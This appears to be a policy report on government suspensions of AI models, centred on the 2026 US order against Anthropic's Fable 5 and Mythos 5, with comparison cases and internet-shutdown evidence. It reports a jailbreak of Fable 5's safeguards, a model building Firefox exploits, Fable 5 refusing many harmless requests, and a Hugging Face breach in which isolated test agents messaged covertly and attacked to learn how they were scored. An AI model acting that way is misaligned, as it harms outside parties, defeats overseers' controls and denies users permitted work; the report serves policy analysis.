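Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of a security fix before the finished update reaches users. Until then, anyone can study the fix to work out what was broken. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an AI model could use these fixes to build attacks. GLM-5.3 built a working attack for each of six recent Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 apiece. Firefox has about 200 million users, and a victim would only have had to open a web page.

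A government that wants to extend a restriction so that defenders can catch up should therefore ask how many users have installed the repair, and how long the repair's code was public before they could install it. A list of repaired flaws would not include either figure. Software makers could also use the extra time to shorten the interval between publishing a fix and delivering it, which would help against every model, not just the restricted one.

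### Hacking and biological weapons

AISI warns against applying its results on hacking to other subjects. Biology may be the most important of these, because an engineered disease could kill far more people than most computer attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that AI models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended biology and chemistry questions, writing laboratory procedures and troubleshooting laboratory work. On that evidence, a model that answers such questions freely seems seriously dangerous in a beginner's hands.

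Knowing a procedure is different from being able to carry it out. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus. One group could use AI models, while the other had only the internet. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%) completed the core tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

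The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect of AI because so few people finished. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and when Hong and colleagues combined the results, they estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances. The models dated from mid-2025, and no similar trial of the stronger 2026 models appears to have been published. The participants were also novices, so the results may not apply to a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step.

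Commey's model suggested that restrictions work best against people without the skill to find another route. But in the laboratory, unskilled people gained little measurable benefit from mid-2025 AI models. If that is still true of newer models, a restriction would contain little of the biological risk from the people it could most easily cut off, though it would contain more if newer models are much better at guiding beginners. Another laboratory trial would help more with this question than further written tests, on which models already beat experts.

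The two dangers also differ in what defenders can do with extra time. A software company can often fix a flaw in days, and the fix costs almost nothing to copy. Vaccines and disease monitoring take far longer to build, so a delay of a few months may leave people nearly as vulnerable as before, though it can still give a developer time to fix its classifier.

A targeted biological restriction should have little effect on honest users, because few people need detailed help with handling dangerous pathogens, whereas almost every organisation needs to find the weak points in its own computers, and its requests often look the same as an attacker's. The small number of legitimate users in biology favours lasting limits on a few functions, with vetted access for the laboratories that need them. Suspending the whole model would add little unless a jailbreak had opened up those functions and no classifier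 could block them again.

### Defenders and vetted access

A suspension takes the model from defenders as well as attackers, and defenders may lose more. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, and Anthropic had given it only to partners in Project Glasswing, which lets trusted organisations use the company's strongest hacking models for defence. Attackers had no ordinary way to use Mythos 5, so withdrawing it could contain only the risk that a partner would misuse it or lose control of an account. The withdrawal also took a strong tool from people who were repairing software.

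The first US organisations to regain Mythos 5 were without it for 14 days, but at the end of June Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, including foreign ones. If defenders have a head start of four to seven months, 14 days is about 7% to 12% of it. A single interruption of that length would be a modest loss, but the loss would be more serious if defenders came to expect interruptions and stopped relying on the model.

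OpenAI also runs a vetted access programme, Daybreak, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using the models with the strongest hacking skills. Z.ai restricted access to GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that it delayed publishing the finished model's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners could examine the model during the delay. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws, but many organisations take longer to install an update.

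The best evidence that these programmes work comes from Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues write that its partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that disclosures of software flaws rose after Mythos Preview appeared, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that AI is finding flaws at scale. This rise is consistent with the Glasswing finding and does not depend on Anthropic's own count.

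Neither finding shows how many attacks the programme prevented. A flaw that a partner finds may be trivial, may stay unrepaired, or may be one that no attacker would have found. A rise in disclosures could also come partly from researchers using other models. OpenAI does not seem to have published comparable results for Daybreak.

A better test would compare software that Glasswing partners examined with similar software they did not, counting how often attackers broke into each over the next year. This should be possible because Anthropic and its partners know which programs they examined. However, they probably examined the most important programs first, and those also attract the most attackers, so the comparison programs would need to have about as many users and past attacks.

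A vetted access programme also needs to include enough defenders to make a difference. A programme limited to a hundred large companies could protect software that millions of people use and still leave out the hospitals that have to install the updates. Adding organisations brings in more defenders but also creates more accounts that an attacker could steal.

### When the danger is inside the company

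All the estimates so far concern people who misuse a model from outside, but the breach of Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, 2026, came out of OpenAI's own hacking tests. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

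Because the agents were not using the public service, e would have been zero for a suspension of ChatGPT, and no amount of possible harm could have justified the disruption to users. The measures that could have stopped the incident were internal to OpenAI: a stricter barrier between the test and the internet, monitoring of messages between agents, and a way to halt research jobs at once. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. The pause affected the company's own work, where the danger had come from, and did not affect its customers.

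An authority could have got this wrong in the first few days. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. Before then, officials who suspected that criminals had used a public AI model might reasonably have considered restricting one. A short suspension would have been defensible only if they had some evidence that a public model was involved. They could have asked the developers to check their internal tests as well as their customer accounts.

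An official choosing a measure would do well to establish the source of the danger before its severity.

| Source of the danger | Measures that can reach it | Measures that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers misusing a hosted model | Stricter classifiers, vetted access, suspension | A pause in the developer's training |
| Copies of an open-weight model | Faster repairs to the software under attack | An order to the developer after release |
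| A stolen account on an approved list | Suspending that account, stronger login checks | Cutting off the general public |
| Agents in a developer's own test | Isolation, a stop command for research jobs | Suspension for customers |

An internal incident can be a sign that a public model built the same way might also behave badly. The models in the July test had reduced safeguards, so their behaviour was weak evidence about ChatGPT, but it would have been a good reason to test the public version. Restricting customers' access would make sense if that test found the same behaviour.

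The breach also shows how a broad restriction could hurt the victim. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. No authority could have switched off Hugging Face's own copy, but a company relying on a hosted model could have lost access in the middle of an attack. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

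Papadatos's point applies to most of the organisations an attacker would choose, and the defenders who used GLM-5.2 were unusually skilled. But the argument about publishing weights is separate from the one about emergency suspensions. Someone who thinks Z.ai should have kept GLM-5.3 closed could still want the security staff of a company under attack to keep whatever model they are using. An order suspending a hosted model could allow this by exempting organisations that are responding to an attack, provided the developer had verified them before the emergency began.

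## Case reports: AI services suspended or blocked in 2025 and 2026

Officials who restrict an AI model in a hurry rarely have good test results. The US Commerce Department and Anthropic never agreed on how dangerous Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were, but the case is well documented because reporters obtained the government's letters and Anthropic argued its side in public. Other governments and companies have tried smaller restrictions, and each avoided a mistake made in the June order.

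### From release to return

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, wherever that person was. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of the letter, reports that the requirement applied "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

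Anthropic could not comply by blocking only some users. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, points out that people sign up for such services without stating their nationality and can hide their location with a VPN. Even an accurate location would not show that an engineer working in San Francisco is a foreign national. By midnight Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone.

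The shutdown also affected people who had never opened Anthropic's app. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check their sales tools, coding software and automated agents, some of which switch to the newest model automatically. Anthropic's other models stayed available. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order therefore cut off access for one of the few outside bodies that could have told the US government how serious the jailbreak was.

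According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter from Lutnick on June 26 allowed a list of organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's foreign staff. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed under the order, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, about 19 days after it went offline.

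The model with fewer safeguards came back first, presumably because only vetted partners could use it.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

US export rules normally apply to goods on public control lists. The Commerce Department can also write to a single company to require a licence for a particular kind of transaction. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has often used them to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before publishing a wider rule. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national in the world, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented.

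*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert cited in a Reuters report carried by Dawn said the department had never used this power before. The second is a rule against exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

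The rule on military intelligence is much narrower than the order and gives no obvious reason to cut off a Canadian programmer. A Russian agent might pose as a Canadian, but he might equally pose as an American, and the order let Americans keep access.

The larger dispute is whether remote use of a model counts as an export, since the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of software as outside its export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not cover it.

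The government has two possible replies. One is that access could transfer a model's abilities without transferring any files, through distillation, in which someone asks the model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this doubtful, because the ban on releases to foreigners in the US exempts a program's machine-readable form, even though skilled people can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

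The other reply is that a dangerous answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to build a cyber weapon. Rozenshtein thinks this is arguable. This argument would justify controls on particular answers, but Lutnick's letter named the models themselves.

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose Canadian developers had lost access, sued on June 23 and described the harm to its business as "existential". The government rescinded the order a week later, and Legion then withdrew the case (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*). No court resolved the legal questions the order raised, so the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

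### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks gave the fullest version of the government's case in an online post on June 13, presenting it as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government. According to his account, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way past the safeguards that separate Fable 5 from the hacking ability of Mythos. Sacks said that when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5, the administration issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it once Anthropic had repaired the flaw.

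Anthropic described a far smaller problem. In its June 12 statement, it wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws. It later tested other models on the material in Amazon's report and said that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to show how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Anthropic said that all eight other models it listed could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

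This is good evidence if Anthropic ran the test fairly, but it covers only what Amazon's researchers had obtained. A patient attacker might have obtained more from Fable 5 with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but outsiders cannot check this claim without the report.

One outsider, Katie Moussouris, reviewed the report at Anthropic's request. She runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She concluded in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. She argued that nobody could stop the model from giving that help without making it worse at defence.

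Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, also thought other models could produce the same findings, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Nearly 150 security leaders signed his letter against the order. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the report, so their signatures are better evidence of what defenders lost than of how dangerous the jailbreak was.

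Other explanations circulated too. An unnamed official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems. Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. *The Once and Future Fable 4*, a commentary, describes another source of alarm. A senator had said the head of the National Security Agency told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours during an exercise. The commentary argues that misunderstandings had inflated the story, which spread on June 11, the day before the order.

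The sides also disagree about whether the government approved the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that officials seemed to accuse the company of releasing the model without explicit approval. President Trump's executive order of June 2 had made such testing voluntary, so Anthropic may not have needed approval.

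| Claim | Who made it | What others add |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work | Sacks | No published evidence |
| Anthropic refused to repair or withdraw Fable 5 | Sacks; an unnamed official said it would not pause the release | Politico also reported requests to withdraw it |
| Other public models could do the same | Anthropic | Stamos and Moussouris broadly agree |
| The government approved the release | An unnamed person close to Anthropic | Officials reportedly complained that it had not |
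| A China-linked group had reached Mythos | One unnamed person | Anthropic says officials did not raise this in talks about the jailbreak |
| US government testers found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong | Anthropic | Only Anthropic has reported this |

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order relied on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" from Amazon's chief executive (S&P Global, 2026). When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which is in another part of the department.

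Kessler also confirmed the order had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments help decide on ordinary licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. He may be right about the letter, but the provision on emerging technology has its own interagency and public-notice process. Four members of the House had asked in June whether the department had followed it.

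### What brought the models back

Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. Fable 5 already refused many harmless requests because Anthropic had given it a wider safety margin than any of its earlier models. Moussouris's prediction that a repair would weaken the model for defenders therefore seems at least partly right, though Anthropic has not published how many more harmless requests the model now refuses.

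According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If this account is correct, the finding is awkward for the government, because it is hard to see why the old safeguards' failure in one narrow case called for a worldwide suspension.

According to Lutnick's letter of June 30, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Mythos, Fable "and future models". The promise about future models has little to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to switch back on, and when such promises help to end a suspension, its length depends partly on bargaining.

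Kessler later told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. That warning makes the process look less voluntary. In late June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, accepted the need for extensive testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". Holding back a new model disrupts users less than suddenly suspending one already in use, because nobody has built their work around the new model yet.

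### Putting the four questions to the order

Keeping hacking tools away from hostile armies is a legitimate aim, but officials and their allies gave several aims, and each implies a different end date for the order. If the problem was the jailbreak, the order should have ended when Anthropic fixed it. If the government needed time to strengthen its own systems, the order should have ended when that work was done, whatever happened to Fable 5.

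Whether the order was suitable depends on its real aim. If Anthropic's tests are right, it did almost nothing to contain the jailbreak, since an attacker could have used GPT-5.5 instead. It was better suited to stopping a Chinese group from copying Mythos, because distillation needs continued access. It would have given the government useful time to protect its systems only if other models could not find the same weaknesses.

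The order did worst on necessity. The best evidence is Lutnick's second letter, in which he exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and more than 100 partner organisations two weeks into the suspension. The staff had been just as easy to identify on June 12, and some of them could help repair the flaw. The partners were known too, although a suspicion that one of them had leaked access would have been a reason to check them first.

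Proportionality is harder to judge for Fable 5's public users. The new classifier did not exist on June 12, and the reported technique resembled ordinary programming, so Anthropic might have had to send most coding requests to an older model for two weeks. This would have annoyed programmers, but people who used Fable 5 to write, study or translate would not have been affected. Nobody has said publicly whether Anthropic could have made this change within hours. If Sacks is right that the company refused any repair, it shares the blame for the outcome, but the government could still have ordered a narrower step than taking the whole model offline.

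Alexy's formula gives a rough idea of the balance. On June 12 the feared harm was serious (4), the evidence for it was between plausible (½) and not clearly false (¼), and losing one model for a few days was a light burden (1). The result is between 1 and 2, so the order passes the test or the two sides are equal. Once Anthropic's comparison was available, the harm the order could prevent looked light (1, with evidence at ½), and the result falls to ½ even if the burden on users was still light.

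That calculation leaves out harms that will outlast the suspension. The R Street Institute expects foreign governments to treat the episode as a reason to build their own AI or buy it elsewhere. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and argues that it undermines international work on AI safety. Both are predictions, but they match what investors seemed to fear about Italian companies in 2023.

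### What a better order would have looked like

Lutnick could have kept the speed of his letter and changed its terms. A narrower order might have had five parts:

- It would apply only to Fable 5's help with software code, and Anthropic would send those requests to an older model.
- Anthropic's staff, vetted defenders and allied government testers would keep their access.
- CAISI would give the tasks in Amazon's report to other public models within three days.
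- The order would lapse after seven days unless CAISI found that Fable 5 gave attackers something those models did not.
- If the order continued, it would end when CAISI confirmed that a repair worked.

The seven days are a guess, but testers can make this kind of comparison quickly, and Anthropic was already claiming on June 12 that GPT-5.5 could do the same. The exemption for vetted defenders would need an exception if officials did suspect a leak among Anthropic's partners.

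A public notice could have accompanied the order without describing the jailbreak. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) lists twelve questions that the four House members, two from each party, put to Lutnick on June 18, including whether the worrying ability was unique to this model, who had tested it, what would end the licence requirement and who would decide. Answers to these questions could have formed the notice, and most would be useless to an attacker. Just Security similarly suggested that the department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it and the likelihood that other models had the same weakness.

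For later cases, Mayer Brown points to 0Y521, an existing holding category in the export rules, where the department could publish the technical features that make a model a concern. The rule would then apply to all developers, so a company that received an order would find it harder to claim that the government had singled it out.

Officials would still have to decide whether the rule measures marginal risk or capability. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) contrasts these two approaches. Under the capability approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control even if other models have it too. If Anthropic's tests are right, a rule based on marginal risk would have left Fable 5 online, while one based on capability would have taken GPT-5.5 offline as well. The June order took Fable 5 offline and left GPT-5.5 online. Hoefer takes the capability view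 seriously because nobody can recall an ability once it has spread. That is a strong reason for caution before a developer publishes a model's weights, but a hosted model can be withdrawn later, which leaves time to compare it with other models.

### DeepSeek in South Korea

In 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, took the much milder step of recommending that DeepSeek suspend new downloads of its chatbot, which had become popular there within weeks of its January release. The commission had found gaps in how the Chinese company explained its use of personal data, and signs that it was passing data to others. DeepSeek acknowledged that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads from February 15.

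People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission advised them not to enter personal information. Downloads resumed on April 28, after 72 days, once DeepSeek revised its privacy terms.

A freeze on new users causes little disruption, because nobody loses a tool they already rely on, but it doesn't protect existing users. In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had been sending the text of users' prompts to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, until April 10. This had continued for existing users for nearly eight weeks after the suspension began.

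A freeze would be even less effective against hacking, because a single attacker who already has an account can do the damage. It is better suited to harms that grow with the number of users, and it gives a regulator time to investigate. The commission could let it run for ten weeks without much harm, as the stopping rule would suggest for a measure that imposes little burden.

### Grok in Southeast Asia

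In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women to make them appear undressed or nearly undressed. Some of the pictures showed children. This harm was already happening, unlike the feared attack in the Fable 5 case.

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed the next week. Malaysia's communications regulator had first sent X and xAI formal notices on January 3 and 8. It judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report abuse. The Philippines lifted its block after about a week, after xAI promised to remove the image-altering function there. Malaysia restored access on January 23, and Indonesia did so on February 1 on condition that the abuse did not recur.

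The blocks cut off all access to Grok, although only one function caused the trouble. They may still pass the necessity test, because only the developer can switch off a single function, and a government that gets no cooperation can do little more than tell internet providers to block the service. Malaysia's regulator, which acted more slowly than Indonesia did, twice asked for a narrower remedy and waited several days before blocking Grok. Its block is therefore easier to justify as necessary than the June order.

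Journalists reported that people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still reach Grok despite the blocks, including with a VPN. A block in Indonesia also could not stop a user abroad from altering an Indonesian woman's photograph. The real remedy was a change X announced in mid-January to stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California were also pressing the company at the time, so it is impossible to say how much the three blocks contributed to the change.

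### Exam days in China

More than 13 million people registered for the June 2025 *gaokao*, China's annual national university entrance exam. During the exam, several of the country's main AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot AI, switched off their chatbots' ability to read photographs. This meant that candidates who smuggled in phones could no longer photograph a question and get an answer. Users who tried the function saw a message that it was unavailable during the exam to keep it fair.

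It isn't clear whether officials ordered this or the companies agreed to it themselves. The measure was narrow in scope and time, since people could still type questions and the disabled function came back after the exam. It inconvenienced some people who were not sitting the exam, such as university students who wanted help with their own work.

The companies also made it harder for cheats to switch to another app, which is how users can get around most restrictions on a single model. The main services acted together, and China blocks most foreign chatbots, so there were few easy substitutes. Photographing an exam question is useful only for a few hours and only with a quick, simple tool, so a determined cheat had little time to find another route, whereas attackers looking for software flaws have months.

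Exam cheating is a smaller emergency than a cyberattack, and the companies knew the exam dates a year ahead, so they had time to plan the restriction. A government facing a new jailbreak doesn't have that time, but it can decide in advance which functions each developer must be able to switch off.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Trigger | Scope | Length | Exit condition | Reasons published |
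|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | A jailbreak and fear of foreign military use | Foreign nationals on paper, all users in practice | 19 days for Fable 5, 14 for the first Mythos 5 users | None in the order | Not by the department; Sacks gave his account online |
| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | Breaches of privacy law | New downloads | 72 days | Compliance with Korean law | Yes |
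| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | The whole chatbot | 22 days | Safeguards against abuse | Yes |
| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | The same | The whole chatbot | 12 days | Effective safeguards | Yes, with the dates of its notices |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | The same | The whole chatbot | About a week | Removal of the image function | Yes |
| Chinese chatbots, 2025 exam | Risk of cheating | Reading photographs | The exam period | End of the exam | A short notice in the apps |

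The June order had the widest reach and the least explanation. The threat may partly explain the lack of detail, since governments keep more secrets about hacking than about privacy. But it does not explain why the order included no condition for lifting it, which Lutnick could have stated in a sentence.

Length is a poor guide to severity. The longest of the six restrictions was probably the lightest, because South Korea left existing users alone.

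Six cases from six countries are too few to show which kind of restriction works best. Apart from the three Grok blocks, which had the same trigger and scope, the cases differ in the threat, the measure and the government at once, so any of these could explain a good or bad result. Nobody has measured the harm the restrictions prevented. No attack using Fable 5 became known during the suspension, but none had become known in the three days before it, and the jailbreak may never have been dangerous.

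All six restrictions ended within 11 weeks, but six cases are too few to rule out that many such measures become permanent. Even if 39% did, there would be about a one in 20 chance of all six ending. The true share could be higher still, because measures that never end tend to be left off lists of temporary ones. Every developer also gave the authorities at least part of what they wanted within weeks, so the cases do not show how long a suspension would last if the company fought it in court for a year, or if attackers were using the model during the dispute.

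## Evidence from internet shutdowns, the pandemic and declared emergencies

Six cases are too few to show how long AI restrictions usually last or how often courts limit them, but other emergency restrictions have a much longer record. Access Now, a digital-rights group, recorded 2,102 internet shutdowns from 2016 through 2025, according to The Indian Express' *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026). Researchers have compared the pandemic rules of dozens of countries, and the public record of US national emergencies covers half a century.

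Internet shutdowns, pandemic rules and declared emergencies are not close matches for suspending an AI model. Like the Commerce Department in June, governments that shut down the internet typically send a private operator a confidential order, and users find out when the service stops. But people who lose the internet also lose mobile payments, news and messages from their families, while people who lost Fable 5 could switch to another model. Pandemic rules, like AI restrictions, burden many harmless people to protect others on uncertain evidence. However, a virus spreads through ordinary contact, so almost anyone who stays at home reduces the danger a little, whereas most AI users pose no danger. Declared emergencies show how long legal powers stay in force, but a power can last for decades and barely affect anyone.

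### Internet shutdowns

*Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), Access Now's latest yearly count, lists at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024. Of these, 125 occurred during armed conflict and 64 during protests or political instability. The total includes blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp or Telegram, which are the closest parallel to suspending one AI model. According to 24 Kanal's *Интернет под давлением* (2026), governments imposed 94 such blocks in 40 countries, up from 77 a year earlier.

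The number of shutdowns counted depends heavily on the definition. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 69 total or partial shutdowns in eight countries for roughly the year to late October 2026, presumably because it leaves out many cases that Access Now includes.

About a quarter of the 2025 shutdowns, 75 in 33 countries, were still running when 2026 began. Some of these had probably just started, but Rosson and Anthonio (2026) find in *Deliberately forgotten* that shutdowns with no end date increase every year. All six of the AI restrictions ended, but six cases are too few to show that AI restrictions have a better record.

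Some shutdowns are plainly broader than their purpose requires. Between May and September 2025, Iraq cut off the internet 36 times nationwide and another 16 times only in its Kurdistan region to stop cheating in exams. China's AI companies addressed the same problem by turning off photo recognition in their chatbots.

### What shutdowns cost and whether they reduce violence

ICRIER, an Indian economic research institute, estimated in 2018 that 16,315 hours of shutdowns between 2012 and 2017 had cost India about $3 billion. 24 Kanal gives a global figure of $19.7 billion for 2025 without naming who calculated it. Such estimates usually multiply the time offline by the value of online business, so they tend to count postponed purchases as lost, and they omit harms that have no price.

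Most of the evidence on the health effects of shutdowns is testimony. When authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cut the internet during fighting around the city of Goma in January 2025, a UN humanitarian official said that the aid response remained "severely hindered". In a case about slow mobile internet in Kashmir, the petitioners gave the Supreme Court of India (2020) a journalist's collection of accounts from doctors, teachers and students. Such accounts show how a shutdown does harm, but not how many people became sicker or died because of it.

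Governments often justify shutdowns as a way to prevent violence. The political scientist Jan Rydzak tested this claim in a 2019 study of protests in India and found that violence tended to increase when shutdowns continued, while peaceful protest showed no such pattern. He suggests that a peaceful march needs more coordination than a riot, so a blackout mainly hampers the people who would have kept the protest peaceful. Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places after Egypt cut off the internet in January 2011. Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government killed more people during network outages, which suggests that it used the outages to support its attacks.

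These studies share a weakness. Officials are most likely to shut down the internet when they already expect trouble, so a shutdown may coincide with violence without having caused it. Research on connectivity in general is also mixed. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach found more organised violence in parts of Africa with mobile coverage, while Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found that coverage reduced insurgent attacks in Iraq. The Internet Society's statement that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals is therefore fair, but the organisation campaigns against shutdowns, and a lack of evidence does not prove that they never work.

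Rydzak's explanation also matters for AI, because a restriction can most hinder the people who make a situation safer. Commey's model gives a similar result when attackers find substitutes for a restricted AI system faster than defenders do.

### *Anuradha Bhasin* and what happened next

In August 2019 the Indian government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir and cut off phone and internet services there. Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*, challenged the shutdown. In January 2020, in *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court held that the government could not suspend the internet indefinitely and that any suspension had to be necessary and proportionate. It also required officials to publish their orders so that people could challenge them, and required review committees to reassess each shutdown at least every seven working days.

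The judges did not lift the shutdown, according to Scroll's *Supreme Court dismisses plea seeking enforcement of guidelines on internet shutdowns*. Slow mobile internet returned in stages in early 2020, but fast mobile internet came back only in February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began. When another group sued over the slow speeds in 2020, the court asked the central government to set up a special committee to decide whether the limits were necessary. Its members were senior officials, including the top civil servant of the territory whose restrictions they were reviewing.

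Many officials also ignored the duty to publish. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that 18 of India's 28 states shut down the internet at least once between 2020 and 2022, and that 11 of them did not publish their orders. According to ThePrint, a lawyer for the Foundation for Media Professionals, which brought several of these cases, told the Supreme Court that every state except Jammu and Kashmir had published its review orders. Yet the foundation later listed seven states that had not proactively published their shutdown orders. Both claims could be true, since they concern different documents, but they show how hard it is even for specialists to establish who complied. Verfassungsblog's *Why don't they just stop stopping the internet?* attributes part of the problem to the lack of a standard procedure for passing Supreme Court decisions on to the officials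 who have to carry them out.

Publication did help end a shutdown in at least one case. West Bengal suspended the internet in 2022 to prevent cheating in school exams, and published its order and the review committee's findings only after someone sued. After reading them, the High Court halted the shutdown as disproportionate.

India wrote several of the court's requirements into new rules in November 2024. An order must state its reasons, area, type of service and duration, and it cannot last more than 15 days. Officials must consider other reasonable means first, and a committee must review the order within five days, according to Singh (2026), in *Explained*. The committee for central government orders consists of three senior civil servants, so the executive still reviews its own orders.

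In October 2026 the government suspended mobile internet for 24 hours within four kilometres of a protest site in Delhi. The Indian Express' *Delhi internet shutdown* reports that the police letter telling phone companies to do this was marked "Top Secret", and that campaigners could not find the underlying order on government websites. The next day the Supreme Court said that internet services should run unhindered. According to Business Today's *'It was a proportionate measure'*, the home secretary replied that the measure was proportionate, given the scale of the situation and the need to prevent disorder in the capital. He added that it had not affected Wi-Fi or broadband, and he asked the court to allow such suspensions when necessary. This shutdown was far narrower than the one in Kashmir, but the government had still not met the court's simplest requirement, which was to publish the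 order.

It is unclear whether the ruling reduced shutdowns. Access Now counted 121 in India in 2019, 108 in 2020, 116 in 2023 and 65 in 2025. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian legal group, recorded 109 in 2019 and 132 in 2020, but only 54 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Govt ordered mobile internet shutdown till 6 pm around Jantar Mantar’* (2026). If the ruling had worked quickly, shutdowns should have fallen clearly in 2020. It may have contributed to the later decline, but so may fewer protests or the cost of shutting down the internet in a more digital economy.

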